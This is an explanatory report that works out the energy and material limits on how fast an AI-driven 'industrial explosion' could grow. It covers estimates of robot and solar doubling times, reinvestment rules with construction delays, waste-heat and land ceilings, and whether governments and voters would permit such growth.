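Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) describes three stages. AI first directs human workers, which might raise physical output about tenfold. Robots then replace the workers, and eventually microscopic machines replace the robots. The tenfold estimate combines better workers, better-run firms and more people doing manual work. It leaves out the extra electricity and fuel the added production would use.

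For the second stage, Forethought estimates in two ways that the number of robots could double in about a year. American manufacturers produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If all of that value were new buildings and equipment, the stock would double in about two years, and better management by AI might halve the time. The other estimate starts from a robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 of work a year, so it pays for itself in five months. Building new factories raises the time to one or two years, and cheap AI labor lowers it to about one.

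Forethought expects robots to get cheaper as production grows, so that their growth rate doubles after every one to five doublings in their number. It suggests days or weeks as the eventual limit on doubling time, because fruit flies can double their population in days and rats in six weeks.

Neither one-year estimate includes the power plants that the new factories would need. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, includes them in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026). His data come from US government tables that list what each of 398 industries buys from the others and what equipment it owns. He used them to calculate how fast the economy could copy itself if robots replaced all workers, factories ran around the clock and owners reinvested everything.

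By one estimate, an automated industrial economy would double in size about every 11 months with the present energy mix. Construction delays and the depletion of easily extracted ores and fuels raise the doubling time to 1.2 years, and letting people consume part of the output raises it to 2.2 years. Powering the economy with solar panels and four hours of battery storage would lengthen the original 11 months to about 18.

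Part 4 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* shows why electricity would limit how fast the rest of a solar-powered economy could grow. The electricity industry would need 1.6 years to produce as much electricity as it takes to replace its own equipment. The equivalent time is about a month for machine tools, 19 days for steel and 10 days for computing hardware.

These rates are for an economy already built for growth. According to *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), electricity generation would take about four years to double starting from today's economy, and another two to double again. Even that would be much faster than any current growth in generation. The plants China added in 2025 can supply about 11 percent of its electricity use, a pace that would double its supply in about seven years.

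### When there is no outside energy left

Carbajales-Dale and colleagues point out that the solar industry could use roughly all of its output for its own growth only while it supplied a small share of the world's electricity.

Suppose an industry produces 1 percent of the world's energy and needs 1.5 times its own output to build the plants that keep it growing. It has to take 0.5 percent of the world's energy from other sources, which few people would notice. If it produced 40 percent, construction would take 60 percent of the world's energy. If it produced two-thirds, construction would take all of it. The industry would have to slow down well before then or find a way to build plants with less energy.

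In *Climbing the Energy Ladder*, Lemoine (2025) works out when an economy can keep growing on its own energy. In his model, robots use energy to build both solar panels and more robots. If robots multiplied more slowly than panels, there would be too few robots to sustain the growth in panels, and a shortage of panels would likewise hold back robots. Steady growth therefore requires both to grow at the same rate.

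Lemoine finds that such an economy can grow indefinitely without new technology, but only if panels produce enough energy relative to the energy used to make them. The requirement is easier to meet when robots are easy to make and last a long time. He calls the favorable case a "net energy ramp", the opposite of the net energy cliff.

The model shows that growth can continue but gives little indication of how fast. In Lemoine's simulation of a related economy without robots, solar energy raised output per person by only 0.2 to 0.3 percent a year.

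### The growth rule with a construction delay

The basic reinvestment rule, f = gT, assumes that a plant starts running as soon as builders have spent the energy to make it. Suppose the power arrives d years later instead. Builders then have to spend energy today on the plants that will open in d years, when the fleet will be e^(gd) times as large. This raises the reinvestment share to gT × e^(gd), the same increase that idle plants cause. Growth is fastest when that share reaches 100 percent:

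g × T × e^(gd) = 1

With a payback time of one year and a delay of two years, g is 0.43, which means doubling every 1.6 years. The table shows the shortest doubling times for other cases, which are calculated from this rule and are not published forecasts.

| Energy payback time | No delay | 6 months | 2 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 years (best current solar farms) | 0.4 years | 0.7 years | 1.3 years | 2.1 years |
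| 1 year (typical solar farm) | 0.7 years | 1.0 years | 1.6 years | 2.6 years |
| 1.5 years (with a day of batteries) | 1.0 years | 1.3 years | 2.0 years | 3.1 years |

Better panels help less when delays are long. Reducing the payback time from 1 year to 0.6 years shortens the doubling time by 40 percent with no delay, but by only 19 percent with a five-year delay.

The delay in this rule is an average, measured from when builders spend the energy. Binder notes that builders use materials gradually, so a factory that takes two years to build has an average delay of about one year. Time in an interconnection queue doesn't count if developers apply early enough.

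A five-year delay is more typical of nuclear power, since a reactor that takes ten years to build has an average delay of about five years. Once running, it takes only two months to produce as much energy as its construction used, but a fleet of such reactors could still double no faster than every 1.4 years, even before counting fuel. Solar farms with a one-year payback and an average delay of one year could double every 1.2 years, because their shorter delay outweighs their much lower EROI.

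These doubling times assume that the economy uses all its energy output to build more power plants. If it used only half, the times for a one-year payback would rise to 1.4 years with no delay, 2.4 years with a two-year delay and 3.6 years with a five-year delay.

### Energy for factories, mines and robots

The energy payback time of a solar panel includes the energy used to run panel factories, but not the energy used to build them. That omission is reasonable when a factory runs for decades. In an economy that doubles every year, most factories are new and have made few panels, so the construction energy per panel is higher.

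If b is the number of years a factory must run before the energy passing through it equals the energy used to build it, then with no delays the rule becomes

g × T × (1 + gb) = 1

Binder's tables imply that b is 235 days for American semiconductor plants and 38 days for aluminum smelters. The shortest doubling time for solar power with a one-year payback would rise from 0.7 to 1.0 years if panel factories resembled semiconductor plants, but would hardly change if they resembled smelters.

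Mines would also need more energy as ores got poorer. An appendix to Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* reports that the average grade of mined copper ore has fallen from about 2 percent in 1900 to 0.5 percent. The grade would fall to about 0.25 percent if the economy grew fivefold, so miners would have to process twice as much rock for each ton of copper. But mining is about 1 percent of economic output, and aluminum can replace copper in most electrical equipment. Binder estimates that poorer metal ores would reduce the economy's growth rate by only about two percentage points.

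Binder assumes that each robot draws about 1 kilowatt and, by working around the clock, replaces about four people. Replacing the world's 3.6 billion workers would then take 900 million robots and 900 gigawatts, a quarter of the electricity the world now generates. This excludes the power needed to run the AI that controls them.

### Solar panels that last one year

A reader commenting on *The Industrial Explosion* objected that a solar-powered factory can't copy itself in less time than its panels take to generate the energy used to make them, which is about a year. Another replied that no law of physics requires it to take that long, and that plants such as duckweed grow much faster on sunlight.

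Binder has since designed a solar power system to test how quickly one could produce as much energy as was used to build it. He replaces the heavy glass panel with a plastic film that weighs about 100 grams per square meter and lasts one year. Robots would unroll it on the ground and staple it down. Batteries made mostly of iron ore would store power for the night, and aluminum lines would carry it 1,000 kilometers. The whole system would take about ten days to produce as much energy as its construction used.

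The film lasts one year and has an energy payback time of ten days, which gives it an EROI of about 35. This is close to the EROI of today's panels, which is 30 for a panel that lasts 30 years and has a payback time of one year. But a fleet of the films could grow about 35 times as fast because their payback time is so much shorter.

Binder calculates that the system could double every 16 days, counting the energy to build the factories and the time to build them and process the materials. That depends on removing nearly every delay. With a ten-day payback, the system would double only every two months if the delay averaged six months, and every five months if it averaged two years.

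The design also assumes decades of engineering progress. One of the battery's catalysts has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests, and nobody makes the film's light-absorbing layers on a large scale. The design is useful for estimating what advanced technology might achieve, but the first doublings of an industrial explosion would probably rely on solar panels much like today's.

### How long until energy use reaches all sunlight

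Exponential growth reaches even very distant limits quickly. If energy use grows at a constant rate r, the time until it reaches a ceiling is

t = k/r, where k = ln(ceiling / present use)

*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) applies this formula to world energy demand of 633 exajoules (EJ) a year, an average of about 20 terawatts (TW; 1 TW is a thousand gigawatts). The sunlight striking Earth carries about 8,600 times as much energy, so k is 9.1. Demand would equal all of that sunlight in about 60 years at 15 percent growth, and in about 300 years at 3 percent.

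The weak step in Nachtrieb and Smith's argument is the growth rate. They take the 15 percent rate from AI's electricity use but apply it to all the energy people use, including fuel for cars and home heating. Their AI figures also seem to cover all data centers. If electricity use grew 15 percent a year at AI-focused data centers alone, starting from the 155 TWh they used in 2025, it would take about 107 years to reach the same ceiling. At their 2025 growth rate of 50 percent, it would take about 40 years. The formula is correct, but it can't predict a date without a reason to expect growth to continue at one rate for so long.

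Nachtrieb and Smith treat AI separately in a computer simulation, where AI demand grows at 15 percent and other demand at 2 percent. In that simulation, solar panels cover the Earth's surface by about 2100. Nachtrieb and Smith also list reasons AI's growth might slow, such as higher electricity prices and more efficient chips.

Smith works for the rocket company Blue Origin, which could profit from the paper's suggestion that building solar collectors in space is the obvious next step. This is a reason to be careful with that conclusion, though it doesn't affect the arithmetic.

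An industrial explosion would make 15 percent growth in all energy use more plausible, because robots would expand every industry at once. Energy use has to double 13 times to equal the sunlight striking Earth, which would take 21 years at one doubling every 1.6 years.

### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that, if energy use grew 15 percent a year, heat from sources such as nuclear fusion would raise Earth's temperature to the boiling point of water in 67 years. They start from the temperature Earth would have without greenhouse gases, about −18°C. Starting from the actual average of about 15°C gives 62 years.

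Warming far short of boiling would do enormous damage, so boiling is a strange choice of limit. By the fourth-power law of radiation, 3°C of warming would require extra heat equal to about 4 percent of the sunlight Earth absorbs, or about 250 times present energy use. Warmer air holds more water vapor, which traps more heat, so about 100 times present use would probably be enough. Energy use growing at 15 percent a year would reach that level in about 31 years, half the time it would take to match all sunlight.

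Solar power adds less heat than other sources because the ground would have absorbed much of the sunlight anyway. Suppose a desert reflects 35 percent of sunlight, while a panel reflects 10 percent and turns 20 percent into electricity. The panel absorbs an extra 25 percent of the sunlight, which adds 1.25 units of heat for each unit of electricity. On darker ground that reflects 15 percent, the same panel adds only 0.25 units. A nuclear plant that is 33 percent efficient adds three units. An economy powered by solar panels could therefore grow larger before it overheated the planet, especially if the panels were placed on darker ground. Computers in orbit would release their heat directly into space.

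### Land and materials

Panels can't collect all the sunlight that reaches Earth. Binder's film would deliver about 40 watts per square meter on average, so covering all the world's land with it would produce about 6,000 TW, or 300 times present energy use. Covering 5 percent of the land, an area almost the size of Australia, would produce 300 TW.

The table compares these limits. The land and 3°C rows are this report's own calculations. The last column uses the 1.6-year doubling time for solar panels with a one-year payback and a two-year delay.

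| Limit | Multiple of present energy use | Time at 15% growth | Time if use doubles every 1.6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels on 5% of land | 15 | 18 years | 6 years |
| 3°C of warming from waste heat | 100 | 31 years | 11 years |
| Solar panels on all land | 300 | 38 years | 13 years |
| All sunlight striking Earth | 8,600 | 60 years | 21 years |

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* estimates in a footnote that world energy use could rise by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, which looks too high. Even the lower figure is more than three times what Binder's panels could produce if they covered all the world's land, and producing that much energy with nuclear power would make the Earth far too hot to live on.

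The lower limits still leave room for a huge amount of computing. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) estimates that present chips could match the processing rate of one human brain with about 10 kilowatts, though this could be wrong by a factor of ten either way. At 10 kilowatts per brain, a tenth of the power from solar panels on 5 percent of Earth's land would run the equivalent of three billion brains.

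Some materials would run short before land does. Binder calculates that 100 TW of his solar power system would need more iodine and cesium than all known reserves contain. Seawater could supply more iodine, and other panel designs might avoid cesium. Copper would last longer. Building 100 TW would take 88 million tons of it, about four years of current mining, and reserves are about 11 times as large. But these amounts cover only one set of panels, which wear out after a year. The economy would have to recycle nearly all of its materials or keep mining replacements.

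Oil would run out sooner than most metals. Binder estimates that building an economy four times as large with present methods would use up most of the remaining oil reserves. Coal would last much longer, but the carbon dioxide from burning it on that scale would cause severe warming long before waste heat mattered.

Chip production could also grow too slowly. One commenter on Part 1 of Binder's series thought it might be the main obstacle to doubling the economy every year. Binder replied that chips make up a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs, but conceded that a bottleneck within a larger industry might not show up in his data. His ten-day payback for computing hardware seems a poor guide to how quickly companies could build chip factories, since even a major upgrade to an existing factory takes about two years.

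### Whether people would allow it

Binder thinks governments would find it hard to prevent an industrial explosion. If one country banned robot factories, another could allow them and become much richer. If output doubled every year, a country that started two years earlier would have four times its rival's output, so each government would fear falling behind.

But the first few doublings would need an enormous amount of land, and landowners, voters and courts can delay construction for years. American voters sided against data centers in almost every local vote in November 2026, and solar farms covering an area almost the size of Australia would affect many more people. Countries with large deserts and few voters to persuade would have an advantage. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill, discusses whether authoritarian governments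 could fall behind in AI and still win the industrial race.

People might also have no use for so much production. Another reader of Binder's series asked who would buy a car every other day. Others replied that an arms race or a project to remake the world could absorb any amount of output. Both are possible, but neither is a normal result of economic growth. A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little evidence of how likely it is. This seems right, because his tables show how fast factories could multiply if their owners wanted nothing else.
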